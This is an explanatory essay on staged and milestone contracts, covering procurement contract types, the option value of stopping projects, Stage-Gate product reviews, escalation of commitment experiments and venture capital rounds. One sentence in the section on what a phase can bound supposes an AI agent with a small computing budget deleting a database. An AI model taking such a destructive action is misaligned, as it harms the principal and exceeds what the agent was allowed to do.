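# Staged and Milestone Contracts for Uncertain Projects, from Venture Capital to AI Agents

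## What staged contracting is and why the right to stop has value

Staged contracting is a way of paying for work whose cost and outcome cannot be known in advance. The funder commits to one stage of the project, reviews the result, and then decides whether to pay for the next. Companies use it to develop products, and venture capitalists use it to finance young firms. Versions of it also appear in drug licensing, NASA's commercial cargo programme and, more recently, work that people hand to AI agents.

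The older alternatives to staged contracts are to agree on one price for the whole job or to reimburse whatever it costs. Both cause problems when the scope of the work is unknown.

### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

Economists call the party that pays, and that decides whether the work continues, the principal. The agent is the party that does the work, such as a founder, a contractor or a project team. (A software system that does the work is an "AI agent", to keep the two apart.)

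Construction uses both of the ordinary contracts, which *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) defines. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the contractor's pay in advance. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. A fixed price gives a strong reason to economise to the contractor, who keeps every dollar saved. But it depends on someone being able to describe the work, and even for an ordinary building the description is incomplete. Drawings prove unworkable on site, the soil differs from the survey, or the owner changes the scope. A contract is incomplete if situations can arise for which it contains no instructions. The paper treats the completeness of a design as the probability, τ, that the plans cover whatever happens. Raising τ costs money, and more so for complex projects.

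When a fixed-price contract turns out to leave out necessary work, the contractor has no duty to do that work unpaid. The two sides have to negotiate a change order, a written amendment with its own price. By then the owner has half a building and the contractor has a crew on site, so either can use the other's sunk investment to force better terms, which economists call hold-up. Even for routine work such as highway paving, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting the contract average about ten percent of the winning bid.

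Cost-plus contracts avoid most of the haggling but create moral hazard, the risk that an agent whose effort the principal cannot see will put its own interest ahead of the principal's. Economists disagree about how much weight to give this risk. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, weighed cost control against risk sharing and competition among bidders, and found that the best contract is never cost-plus. It is usually an incentive contract, in which the contractor's pay depends partly on its costs. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, also counted the cost of renegotiating an incomplete design, and found cost-plus preferable to a fixed price for more complex projects. The second result seems more relevant to work of unknown scope, where it means accepting weak cost control as a smaller problem than renegotiation.

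US federal rules draw the line in roughly the same place. The Department of Energy's *Part 16* (2026) requires a firm fixed price when the risk is minimal or reasonably predictable. *Subpart 16.3* of the federal acquisition rules permits cost reimbursement only when an agency cannot define its requirements, or estimate the costs, well enough for a fixed price. A cost-reimbursement contract sets a ceiling, and a contractor who exceeds it without approval does so at its own risk. But if spending reaches the ceiling with the work half done, the agency must either raise the ceiling or accept an unfinished result. The federal government is now pushing for fixed prices, which *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon* (Crowder, 2026) describes as shifting cost risk onto defence contractors. That shift does not help an agency define the scope of uncertain work.

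### Staging as a third arrangement

The Department of Energy text also hints at another approach. It advises contracting officers not to keep using cost reimbursement for long once experience "provides a basis for firmer pricing". Staging organises the whole contract around the fact that this experience comes from doing some of the work.

A phase is a part of the project with its own budget, time limit and expected result. A gate is the review between two phases at which the principal decides whether to continue, change, pause or stop the project. A milestone is a result agreed in advance that, once achieved, triggers a payment or permission to continue.

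Later phases can be funded through rounds or tranches. In a round, the parties negotiate the price and terms of new financing when the project needs it, as venture capitalists and founders do. A tranche is part of a sum the parties have already agreed, which the principal releases when the agent meets a milestone. A round lets the price reflect what the last phase revealed, but it exposes the agent to hold-up, because the parties bargain again after the agent has sunk months of work into the project and may have no other funder. With a tranche, the price is already set, but someone has to write the milestone before the work that would show what a sensible milestone is, so the problem of the incomplete contract remains, though it is smaller.

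Staging determines when the principal commits to each phase, and the phase can then carry a fixed price or reimburse costs. A few months of work are easier to describe than a whole project, so a fixed price may suit a phase even when it would be unworkable for the project. Staging adds an option to abandon to both of these older contracts, giving the principal the right, but not the duty, to stop paying after learning more.

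### What the option is worth: an example

Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 30% chance of paying 25 and a 70% chance of paying nothing. The expected return is 7.5, so funding it in full at the start is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, and a sensible principal declines.

Now suppose the same work is split into a test costing 2 and a build costing 8, and the test shows for certain whether the project is good. The principal pays 2 for the test. In 30% of cases the project is good, and the principal pays another 8 to collect 25, a gain of 17. In the other 70% the principal stops. The expected value of the staged project is −2 + 0.3 × 17 = 3.1.

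The improvement of 5.6 comes entirely from the 8 that the principal keeps in 70% of cases (0.7 × 8 = 5.6). The project's odds, payoff and total cost are unchanged.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 projects, 30 are good, and 27 of those pass; 70 are bad, and 14 of those pass. The principal builds the 41 that pass and gets paid for the 27 good ones, so the average value per project is −2 + 0.27 × 25 − 0.41 × 8 = 1.47. This is 1.63 less than with the perfect test. Building the 14 bad projects accounts for 1.12 of the difference, and stopping three good ones accounts for 0.51.

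| Arrangement | Value | Expected spending | Largest possible spending | Chance of spending 10 for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything at once | −2.5 | 10 | 10 | 70% |
| Perfect test, then decide | 3.1 | 4.4 | 10 | 0% |
| Fallible test, then decide | 1.47 | 5.28 | 10 | 14% |
| Test, but never stop | −2.5 | 10 | 10 | 70% |

In the last row, the principal runs the test and holds the review but builds regardless of the result, so the value falls back to −2.5 however good the test is. Gates that never stop a project are a familiar complaint about product development in companies, and in this example they add no value, even before subtracting the cost of the meetings. The loss is proportional to the share of bad results the principal overrides. If the test is perfect and that share is g, the project is worth 3.1 − 5.6g, which reaches zero when g is about 55%.

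One common reason for overriding bad results is escalation of commitment, which means continuing to fund a failing project because much has already gone into it. But continuing after a mediocre result is not in itself a sign of escalation. In the example, the 2 spent on the test can't be recovered at the gate, so the principal should build if the chance of success times 25 exceeds 8, which requires a chance above 32%. Funding everything at once required a chance above 40%. A project with a 35% chance after its test is therefore worth finishing, although nobody should have committed the whole 10 at those odds.

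The perfect test reduces expected spending from 10 to 4.4, but the largest possible spending stays at 10. Staging alone therefore doesn't help a principal that must never pay out more than 6, because every successful project requires the full amount. The perfect test does limit the principal's loss to 2, because the whole 10 is spent only when the project returns 25. With the fallible test, the principal still has a 14% chance of spending all 10 and getting nothing back. The maximum of 10 also assumes that the build cannot overrun, since the gate before it would not stop an overrun.

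### What makes a test worth paying for

Staging can even raise the maximum an investor might spend. The test in the example above was part of the work, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, consider one that adds to the cost. A startup needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so its expected value is −$1 million. An experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, while bad news would reduce it to zero. After good news, the investment would be worth $100 million minus its $11 million cost, or $89 million. The experiment is therefore worth up to 10% of that, or $8.9 million. It can thus make sense for an investor to refuse to spend $11 million on this startup outright but accept a staged plan that might cost $19.9 million, including the experiment.

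The value of the test depends on its price and on how well its results separate good prospects from bad. The price has a strong effect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that if the experiment costs $5.5 million instead of $8.9 million, the plan still breaks even with a second stage that costs as much as $45 million. Money therefore flows to projects that are cheap to test. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found a relative shift towards innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and away from complex technologies whose early experiments cost more and reveal less.

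Information from an experiment is valuable only if someone can act on it (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*). A good result is worth little if investors have no money for the next phase, and a bad result is worth less if the principal has given up its freedom to stop. Founders dislike investors who shut companies down, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that an investor may build a reputation for patience to attract them. Such an investor gains less from learning that a project is bad, and so tends to avoid the most experimental projects, where that knowledge would have been worth most.

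### A rule for many gates

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to continue a project that the principal can review at any moment. A project with one test and one build is a special case. In their model, the principal pays costs as the work proceeds and cannot recover them. The principal can quit at any point, but receives nothing unless the last stage is completed.

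Three numbers describe such a project at any time: the expected cost of completing it, C; the expected benefit, μ; and the standard deviation of the benefit, σ, which measures how widely the benefit could still vary. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to C, so when C has halved, σ has halved too.

If the principal had to decide once and for all, it should go ahead when μ is at least C. With the right to stop, the rule becomes: continue if and only if

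C ≤ E(Y | Y ≥ μ), where Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. That average always exceeds μ, so a project can satisfy the rule even when its expected benefit is below its cost. The larger the spread σ, the further below cost the expected benefit can be. If C = 10 and σ = 5, the principal should continue if the expected benefit is above roughly 8. The cutoff drops to about 3 when σ = 10 and about −10 when σ = 20. It falls below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times C.

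A negative cutoff means that paying for the next step can be right even when the finished project has a negative expected value before costs. The principal is paying to find out whether the project is much better than average, and will quit if it is not. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a seismic test in oil exploration. The test does not change what drilling would earn, but it is cheap and can reveal whether drilling would be profitable. Commissioning it may therefore be sensible even where drilling straight away would lose money.

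Under this rule, a principal at a gate should also continue after average progress when the spread is small relative to the cost, because the cutoff falls along with the remaining cost. When the spread is very large and the project is close to its cutoff, the principal should stop unless results are better than expected. If the order of the work is flexible, the steps that remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost should come first. For a new aircraft, wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty and use little of the budget.

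Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly with the projects that most need staging. The model assumes that past spending doesn't help predict future spending, so uncertainty about costs has no effect on the decision. In practice, an overrun in the first phase usually suggests that the second will also cost more than planned. The model also assumes that beliefs change in small steps, which rules out sudden breakthroughs and setbacks.

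Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (1981), applied the rule to a possible $10 billion US subsidy programme for making liquid fuel from coal. They judged that the programme would remove uncertainty equal to a standard deviation of $10 in the cost per barrel. Under the rule, it was therefore worth starting if the fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil. They estimated that the fuel would cost $44 a barrel, against $30 for oil, so the gap of $14 was too wide. They recommended starting anyway because they thought oil would probably become more expensive. If half of the synthetic fuel's cost rose along with the oil price, that price would have to grow by more than 3.2% a year in real terms to justify starting.

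So the verdict depended on an oil-price forecast and on the $10 standard deviation, which came from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists. The cutoff was more sensitive to that standard deviation than to the size of the subsidy. This is a general weakness of the method, because the spread of possible outcomes is the hardest input to measure and anyone keen to start a project has a reason to set it high.

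In practice, no principal reviews a project continuously. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would be nearly as good as continuous review. When they allowed only one stopping point, after the whole subsidy had been paid, every cutoff fell by more than half.

### What a phase can bound

In both the example and the rule, each phase limits spending, and a principal who stops loses no more than the money already spent. Real contracts may also limit other things, or may need to.

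Time is one of them. A project can stay within its budget and still drag on for years, delaying whatever depends on it. Weitzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the timing and speed of development, so deadlines have no role in it.

An agent's actions before the next gate can also cost the principal far more than the phase's budget. A contractor can knock down a supporting wall on the first morning, a project team can sign a ten-year supply agreement, and an AI agent with a few dollars of computing budget can delete a database. Roberts and Weitzman set the payoff from quitting at zero, which holds only if the phase leaves the principal with nothing more to pay for.

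The hardest thing to limit may be what the agent is trying to achieve during the phase. Roberts and Weitzman's project has no agent, so no one tries to influence the results. An agent whose next payment depends on a gate has a reason to work on the result that the gate examines, and some of that work may be window dressing, which makes a project look good without making it good. In the worked example, the test passed 20% of bad projects. If window dressing raises that share to 50%, the value of the staged project falls from 1.47 to −0.21, even if the agent meets every budget and deadline.

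## Product development in companies: phases, gates and projects that are not stopped

By the 1960s NASA was running its projects in phases, with a management review before each new phase. Those reviews dealt mainly with engineering, such as whether a design worked and whether the contractors had finished what they had promised. A company launching a product also faces the risk that the product will work but find no buyers.

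In the 1980s, Robert Cooper, now an emeritus professor at McMaster University, built a version of the phased review around that commercial risk and called it Stage-Gate. Cooper and Zhao (2026) recall in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* that companies of the time often lacked market information, approved projects without clear criteria and had too many projects competing for the same resources.

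### One cycle, from idea to launch

Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a major project into five phases, which follow an open-ended search for ideas. A gate comes before each phase, so Gate 3 comes before the third phase, development.

| Phase | What the team does | What it delivers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Scopes the market and the technology quickly, mostly from existing sources | A clear concept and a first view of whether it is attractive and feasible |
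| 2. Business case | Interviews customers, checks feasibility, estimates returns and risks | A product definition, financial forecasts and a plan for the next phase |
| 3. Development | Designs the product and the process for making it | A working prototype that customers can test |
| 4. Testing | Runs field trials and trial production | Evidence that the product works, that customers accept it and that the company can make it at scale |
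| 5. Launch | Starts full production, marketing and sales | Results for a review after the launch |

The team knows in advance what it must bring to each gate. The gatekeepers then judge the project against criteria, which companies commonly sort into must-meet and should-meet. A must-meet criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the product is legal or whether it fits the company's strategy, and one "no" is enough to stop the project. The project earns points on should-meet criteria, such as the size of the market or the product's advantage over rivals, so a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another.

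Cooper's current version also separates readiness (whether the team has done the work the next phase depends on) from business value. To judge value, Cooper recommends combining a risk-adjusted financial model with a scorecard, because the data in financial models are often uncertain or biased. The bias is unsurprising, since the team that wants the project to continue also prepares much of the evidence.

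The gatekeepers are senior managers from several departments who control the money and people that the next phase needs. For larger projects, the business's leadership team joins from Gate 3 onwards. The gatekeepers can choose "go", "kill", "hold" or "recycle" (send the project back for more work). A "go" comes with a budget, a number of staff, a timeline, a list of deliverables and the date of the next gate. Cooper insists on settling these in the meeting, because otherwise a company can approve a project and then fail to staff it.

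Suppose the five phases of a project cost $20,000, $180,000, $1.5 million, $500,000 and $3 million. A company that stops at Gate 3 has spent $200,000 of a possible $5.2 million. If it stops at Gate 5, it has spent $2.2 million but still saves the $3 million launch cost. Cooper compares this to poker, where the bets get larger as the players see more cards.

A "go" decision therefore limits the money, staff and time for one phase. Cooper's list of gate decisions includes no limit on what the team may promise customers or suppliers during that phase, so a company has to control those promises in other ways, such as by restricting who can sign contracts.

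### What studies of companies have found

Estimates of how many companies use Stage-Gate vary widely. Cooper cites a benchmarking study by APQC, an American productivity organisation, in which 88% of US firms that develop products used some version of it. A later global survey by the Product Development and Management Association found that about 54% of companies used Stage-Gate or a similar structured process. In *Modified Stage-Gate Regimes*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, 48.6% said their companies used the traditional form. Others had modified it, apparently to make it more efficient, without giving up much novelty in their products.

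Cooper co-founded and formerly ran a company that sells services based on Stage-Gate, and so has a financial interest in the subject. The benefits Cooper lists, such as development times that were often 30% shorter, are self-reported by user companies. APQC and Cooper's Product Development Institute jointly ran another benchmarking study, *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch*, which covered 211 businesses. It identified the top performers and looked for practices that set them apart. This design can't establish whether good gates make companies successful or whether successful companies have the resources for good gates. According to the article itself, there is a lack of hard evidence on which governance structure works best.

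Independent evidence is more mixed. Thamhain (2000), in *Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes*, studied project teams at large technology companies through questionnaires, interviews and observation. Many managers who had tried phases and gates reported disappointments, including more administration, stifled decisions and accountability that moved away from the project team. Thamhain still concluded that the method works if companies install and manage it properly. This claim is hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on poor management.

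Cooper and Zhao report that only 30% of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market. This rate should be compared with the chance of success at which a project becomes worth building, rather than with a coin toss, as they do. That threshold was 32% in the worked example in the previous section, and it would be lower for a product with a larger payoff. A low success rate may therefore mean that gatekeepers are approving bad projects, or that they are sensibly accepting a low chance of success in return for a large payoff.

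*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) compares firms that drop some of their projects during development with firms that don't. Firms that drop projects run more projects, and more varied ones. They also tend to allocate resources in sequence, employ managers for the whole portfolio and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. Klingebiel and Rammer suggest that having many projects makes it easier to see other uses for the money. A company with only one project may have a gate but no obvious other use for the money it would save by stopping.

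### Strict gates and novel products

Applying gate criteria more strictly may harm novel products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that had used Stage-Gate. Projects that faced strict, objective criteria at gate after gate were less flexible. Inflexible projects more often failed to learn, especially where technology was changing quickly. For novel products, failure to learn was associated with worse market performance.

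A plausible reason is that a team whose product definition has passed Gate 3 expects the gatekeepers to judge it against that definition at Gate 4. If the team then learns that customers want something different, changing the product puts that approval at risk. This matters less for a small improvement to an existing product, because the team knew most of what customers wanted at the start.

All 120 projects used Stage-Gate, so the survey compares strict gates with looser ones and can't show how the projects would have done without gates. Because it wasn't an experiment, strictness may also partly reflect other differences between the companies. Still, the finding counts against tougher reviews. The harm arises in projects that pass, so a strict gate could weaken a novel product even if it never stops a bad one.

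Gates may also stop good projects. *Get fat fast* examines this problem for projects whose workload is usually underestimated at the start. Such a project will look late and over budget at an early gate even if the product is promising, and a gatekeeper would be wrong to treat the delay as evidence against the product.

### Why bad projects get through

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, reviewed how the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects. In the early phases, business cases were so uncertain that they were hard to disprove. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on completing the project, which discouraged them from updating its business case. When a business case did get worse, the project attracted more attention within the company, which appeared to make stopping it less likely.

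This is a serious problem for estimates of what staging saves. In the $5.2 million example, the company saves more the earlier it stops a project, but the evidence against a project is weakest at the early gates.

Psychologists have also looked for a cause in the people who decide. In the classic experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), participants played an executive at a company with falling income and chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million for development. They then saw five years of results. Half learned that the division they had chosen was still losing money while the other had recovered, and half learned the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions. A separate group made only this later decision and read that someone else had made the earlier one. People put far more money into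 the failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

Staw's explanation, that people want to justify decisions they are personally responsible for, has not held up well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. However, the replication did not ask the responsible group to write a short justification of their choice, as Staw had, and this step may have strengthened commitment in the original. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

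Staw's task also leaves open whether putting money into the failing division was a mistake, since a struggling division might be where another million would do most good. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, removed this ambiguity. Their participants, MBA students and mid-level managers, considered a $2.5 million investment in an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, they learned that market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. An analyst's report showed that selling the equipment at a guaranteed price would bring in more than the company could expect to earn by continuing. Of 130 participants, 68 (52%) kept the product.

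The experiment also separated responsibility from belief. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and then ran the product. Others only gave an anonymous opinion before their boss decided, and spent the two years on another project. The responsible group was more likely to continue, but once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for each participant's current opinion of the product, the remaining effect of responsibility was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). That doesn't rule out a modest effect in a sample this small. Early optimism clearly did matter. People who had started with a high opinion of the product read the new figures more favourably than was justified, and gave less weight to a factor once it had turned out badly.

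If optimism is enough to bias a gatekeeper, even one who isn't the project's champion may be biased in its favour after reading a persuasive business case at Gate 3. In Cooper's scheme, the leadership team takes part in Gates 3, 4 and 5 of a large project, so the people who decide on the launch have probably already approved the product twice.

Novelty seems to make projects even harder to stop. *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (Schmidt and Calantone, 1998) describes an experiment in which managers decided at every stage of an imaginary project whether to continue. Some were developing an innovative product and others a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both groups saw the same performance figures, which fell further below target at each stage. The managers with the innovative product were more optimistic, more committed and more likely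 to continue, in some cases all the way to the market.

Some of this patience could be rational early in a project. Roberts and Weitzman's rule from the previous section favours continuing when the possible outcomes vary widely, as they usually do for a new kind of product. But that argument depends on being able to quit later, and little of that option remains at the launch gate.

Schmidt and Calantone returned to the question in 2002 with a scenario about a new airbag sensor, and again found that managers tended to persist with failing projects, particularly innovative ones. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, used a version of that scenario in 2026 with 126 European managers who had recently taken part in product decisions. In their version, the company had already spent €15.68 million and the launch would cost another €3 million.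 The forecasts missed every target, with an expected annual profit of €250,000 against the required €500,000. At that rate, recovering the launch cost alone would take twelve years.

Nickel and colleagues asked managers how willing they were to fund an airbag sensor, and varied what the managers read about their previous project. Some read that they had backed a brake sensor that failed, and others that they had advised against one and watched a competitor succeed with a similar product. Those who read about the missed opportunity were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was fairly small, but it shows that a gate decision can depend on which mistake the manager made last, which has nothing to do with the merits of the new project.

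### Remedies and how well they work

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to stop a failing product, and tested five ways to reduce their bias toward continuing. Bringing in a new decision maker worked best, by a small margin, followed by committing in advance to a stopping rule that someone else had set. Neither better information nor letting executives write their own stopping rule at launch helped much. Biyalogorsky and colleagues note that some executives ignored the rule they had written. None of the five methods removed the bias completely.

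Evidence from outside product experiments is consistent with this. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found conditional support in a working organisation for separating the first decision from later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

Outsiders, however, know less about the project. Thamhain recommends nearly the opposite, that gate reviewers join early, have a stake in the project, attend its design reviews and ideally be the people who will receive the work. Such reviewers are better placed to notice a hidden technical problem, but they will also have had months to form a favourable opinion. A company could ask them to report on the state of the work and leave the funding decision to someone who had no part in the earlier approvals.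 That would fit the experiments, although none tested this combination.

Withholding money is a stronger measure than asking for a decision. If the next phase has no budget until the gatekeepers release it, the project stops by default when the company does nothing. Experiments on escalation mostly ask people what they would decide, so they provide little evidence about teams that have run out of money. The best evidence for withholding money is indirect. The firms that Klingebiel and Rammer found to drop projects also tended to allocate resources in sequence. These firms also rewarded efficient abandonment, which matters because people who recommend stopping a project may otherwise put their own jobs at risk. A former head of Eastman Kodak reportedly called one project "the world's fastest failure" and counted its team as a success because it had rightly given up on the product.

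Fixing the criteria beforehand is harder to recommend without reservation. It is one of the two best remedies in the experiments, but Sethi and Iqbal linked strict, repeatedly applied criteria to inflexible projects. The two findings may be compatible if the company fixes only the limits for stopping the project, such as a maximum production cost or a minimum number of customers willing to pay, and leaves the team free to change the product. No study here has tested that either.

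### Cooper's reply to the charge of rigidity

Cooper has long maintained that the critics misunderstand the method. *Perspective*, Cooper's 2008 article on the state of Stage-Gate, describes the method as neither linear nor rigid. In newer versions, activities from different phases can overlap, and within a phase the team works in short cycles, building something, showing it to customers and revising it.

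Overlapping phases saves time but weakens the limit on spending. In the $5.2 million example, a company that does a third of the launch work during testing has spent $3.2 million by Gate 5 instead of $2.2 million. Stopping the project there saves $2 million rather than $3 million.

By August 2026 Cooper was conceding more, writing with Zhao that in many firms gates have become rituals, where teams work on slide decks and rehearse presentations at the expense of learning from customers. They blame this window dressing on the way companies have used the method rather than on the method itself. They also doubt that go or kill decisions can get much better, because people judge uncertain prospects so badly. Since AI has made it much faster to build and test prototypes, they propose a "Conditional Go", in which gatekeepers approve a project unless there is a good reason not to and spend the meeting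 deciding which tests should come next.

Whether this proposal helps depends on how much the company spends on bad projects before stopping them. In the previous section's worked example, an imperfect test passed 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Suppose a Conditional Go passes all the good ones but also half of the bad ones. Out of 100 projects, the company gains three good ones, worth 17 each after the cost of building them, and takes on 21 more bad ones, which lose 8 each. The average value per project falls from 1.47 to 0.3. Now suppose the company stops those 21 at a later check, after spending only 2 on each. The extra loss is then 42 instead of 168, against a gain of 51, and the lenient gate is slightly better than the strict one.

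So a Conditional Go can work, but only if later checks stop projects, and the experiments on escalation give little reason to expect that people who have already approved a project will stop it. Sethi and Iqbal also examined an earlier proposal to relax gate evaluations by making approvals conditional, and found that it did not reduce the harm from strict criteria. Cooper and Zhao acknowledge the danger of a process that never stops a project, which critics of rapid software-style development have called a "perpetual-go machine". They propose a dashboard that tracks each project's value and chance of success daily, so that gatekeepers can call a review as soon as the figures get worse. They looked for an existing dashboard of this kind for product development and could not find one.

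## Venture capital: financing a company one round at a time

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that have little revenue and few assets a bank would accept as security. They usually give a company only enough money to operate for a limited period, and its founders have to persuade investors to buy more shares before the money runs out.

Financing a company in rounds changes what happens when nobody makes a decision. A corporate project often continues unless gatekeepers stop it, but a startup runs out of money for wages and closes unless an investor chooses to fund another round.

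### How a round works

Suppose a startup raises $3 million and spends $150,000 a month more than it earns. The money will last 20 months. Finding new investors can take several months, so the founder has to start the search a little more than a year after raising the money. Investors will judge the company on what it has achieved by then.

The company and the investors first agree on what the company is worth without the new money. If they settle on $20 million and the investors put in $5 million, the investors own 5/25 of the company, or 20%. A founder who held 60% before the round holds 48% after it.

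*Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005) describes the usual terms. Investors buy convertible preferred shares, which give them first claim on whatever is left if the company closes and turn into ordinary shares if it is sold or goes public. They seldom control a majority of the board, although their control tends to increase when the company falls short of expectations. Their main power is deciding whether to invest in the next round. An existing investor knows the company better than outsiders do, so if that investor declines to take part, outsiders usually stay away too and the company shuts down.

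A round limits how much a company can spend, but only loosely limits how long it can run, because a founder can make 20 months of money last much longer by laying off half the staff. A founder with bad news can therefore delay the next gate, while a project team in Cooper's scheme can't easily do so because the date of its next gate is already set.

### What investors guard against

A founder sees the company every day and may learn long before the investors that its product won't sell. If the company closes, the founder loses a job and perhaps years of work, and so is strongly tempted to say nothing and keep spending. Short rounds limit how much money can be lost this way.

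Reviewing a company also takes time, so investors should do it most often where hidden trouble would cost them most. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) predicts more frequent reviews for three kinds of company. The first has few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, so investors could recover little by selling them if the company failed. The second gets much of its value from growth options, meaning opportunities it might take up later, which leave the founder more room to pursue pet projects. The third has assets that are specific to its own business and worth little to anyone else, as is common in research-heavy firms.

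Gompers tested these predictions on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. He measured staging by the amount invested, the time between rounds and the total number of rounds, and compared these with three ratios for each company's industry: tangible assets to total assets, market value to book value (which is high when investors expect growth), and research intensity. As predicted, reviews were more frequent in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher market-to-book ratios and more research.

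Using industry ratios was sensible, because a single company's figures would partly reflect how well it was doing. But the actual time between rounds may still differ from what the investors planned. A company that reaches its targets early may raise money again after eight months because investors are eager, and in the data it looks just like a company that investors are watching closely.

Distance offers a cleaner test, since it makes visits more expensive without changing the product. In *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, Tian (2011) found that investors farther from a company used more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. The pattern held whether or not the company belonged to a close-knit local community, where a founder's reputation might have reduced the need for monitoring. Investors choose which distant companies to back, so this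 isn't an experiment, but it suggests that they use short rounds in place of visits.

A similar pattern appears in public markets. According to *Public market staging* (2012), companies with more intangible assets and research raise less of the money they need in their initial public offering and return to investors sooner.

Witt and Brachtendorf (2006), in *Staged financing of start-ups*, however, found no support in a sample of German startups for the idea that investors stage their money to control founders. The cost of arranging extra rounds mattered, and so did shifting external risk onto the founders. When investors haven't promised the next round, founders bear more of the risk that the market turns against the company.

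Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, also studied Germany but reached a different conclusion. They read the contracts and business plans for 464 investment rounds between 1991 and 2004, from a random sample of 290 companies whose investors had support from KfW, a German state development bank. Uncertainty and unequal information both made staging more likely. The result on unequal information contradicts Witt and Brachtendorf, but the result on uncertainty does so less, because an investor in an uncertain project would want the option to abandon it even if every founder were honest. Fear of hidden failure is probably one reason for staging, but the evidence that it is the main reason depends heavily on American data.

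### The founder who could leave

Staged financing can also be explained without uncertainty or wasted money. In *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999), the venture is profitable but depends on the founder, who can always threaten to leave and so cannot make a binding promise to accept the agreed terms once the investor's money is sunk.

Suppose a venture costs 10 and will return 16 if the founder completes it. The investor pays the whole 10 upfront in exchange for a promise of at least 10 back. The founder spends the money on wages and specialised equipment, which are worth nothing without the founder. The founder can now threaten to walk out unless the investor accepts less. If the talks fail, both sides get nothing, so suppose they split the 16 equally. The investor gets back 8 after paying 10. An investor who foresees this won't fund the venture, even though it would return 6 more than it costs.

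Now suppose the investor pays 5 at the start and 5 halfway through. If the founder makes the threat right after the first payment, the second is still unpaid, so the two sides bargain over 16 − 5 = 11. Half of that is 5.5, which is more than the investor has paid, and the threat gains the founder nothing.

By the time the second payment is due, the first phase has produced a prototype, some documents and a trained team. Suppose another firm would pay 4 for these without the founder. The early work then serves as collateral for the second payment. If the founder makes the threat after that payment, the investor can fall back on the 4, and only the other 12 is open to bargaining. The investor gets the 4 plus half of the 12, for a total of 10, which equals the amount paid in.

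This result holds only if the first phase produces something that other people can use. If all the knowledge stayed in the founder's head, the investor would again get 8 for 10 and would never begin. A principal worried about this hold-up should therefore ask early for working documents and a team that understands the product, even if they slow the work a little.

Neher's argument offers a second possible explanation for Gompers's data. A company with few tangible assets offers little collateral, so Neher's theory implies that it needs more staging. Investors in such industries may keep rounds short because they fear hidden failure, because they fear the founder will renegotiate, or for both reasons.

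### Learning from a founder who controls the evidence

In the oil and aircraft examples from the first section, the principal ran a test and learned from the result. In venture capital, the founder runs the test with the investor's money, and the investor may be unable to see whether it took place. Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, examined how this affects the decision to stop.

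Their project is either good or bad. A bad one never succeeds. A good one succeeds in each phase with probability p, provided that the founder spends the money on it, and then pays R. If α is the current belief that the project is good, the belief after another phase without success is

α′ = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + 1 − α].

Suppose each phase costs $1 million, p is 20%, R is $20 million and both sides start at α = 70%. After one phase without success, the belief drops to 65%. With each further failure it falls to 60%, 54%, 49%, 43%, 38%, 33%, 28% and then 24%. A phase is worth its cost if α × 0.2 × 20 is at least 1, which requires α to be at least 25%. A founder investing personal money would therefore quit after nine phases without success.

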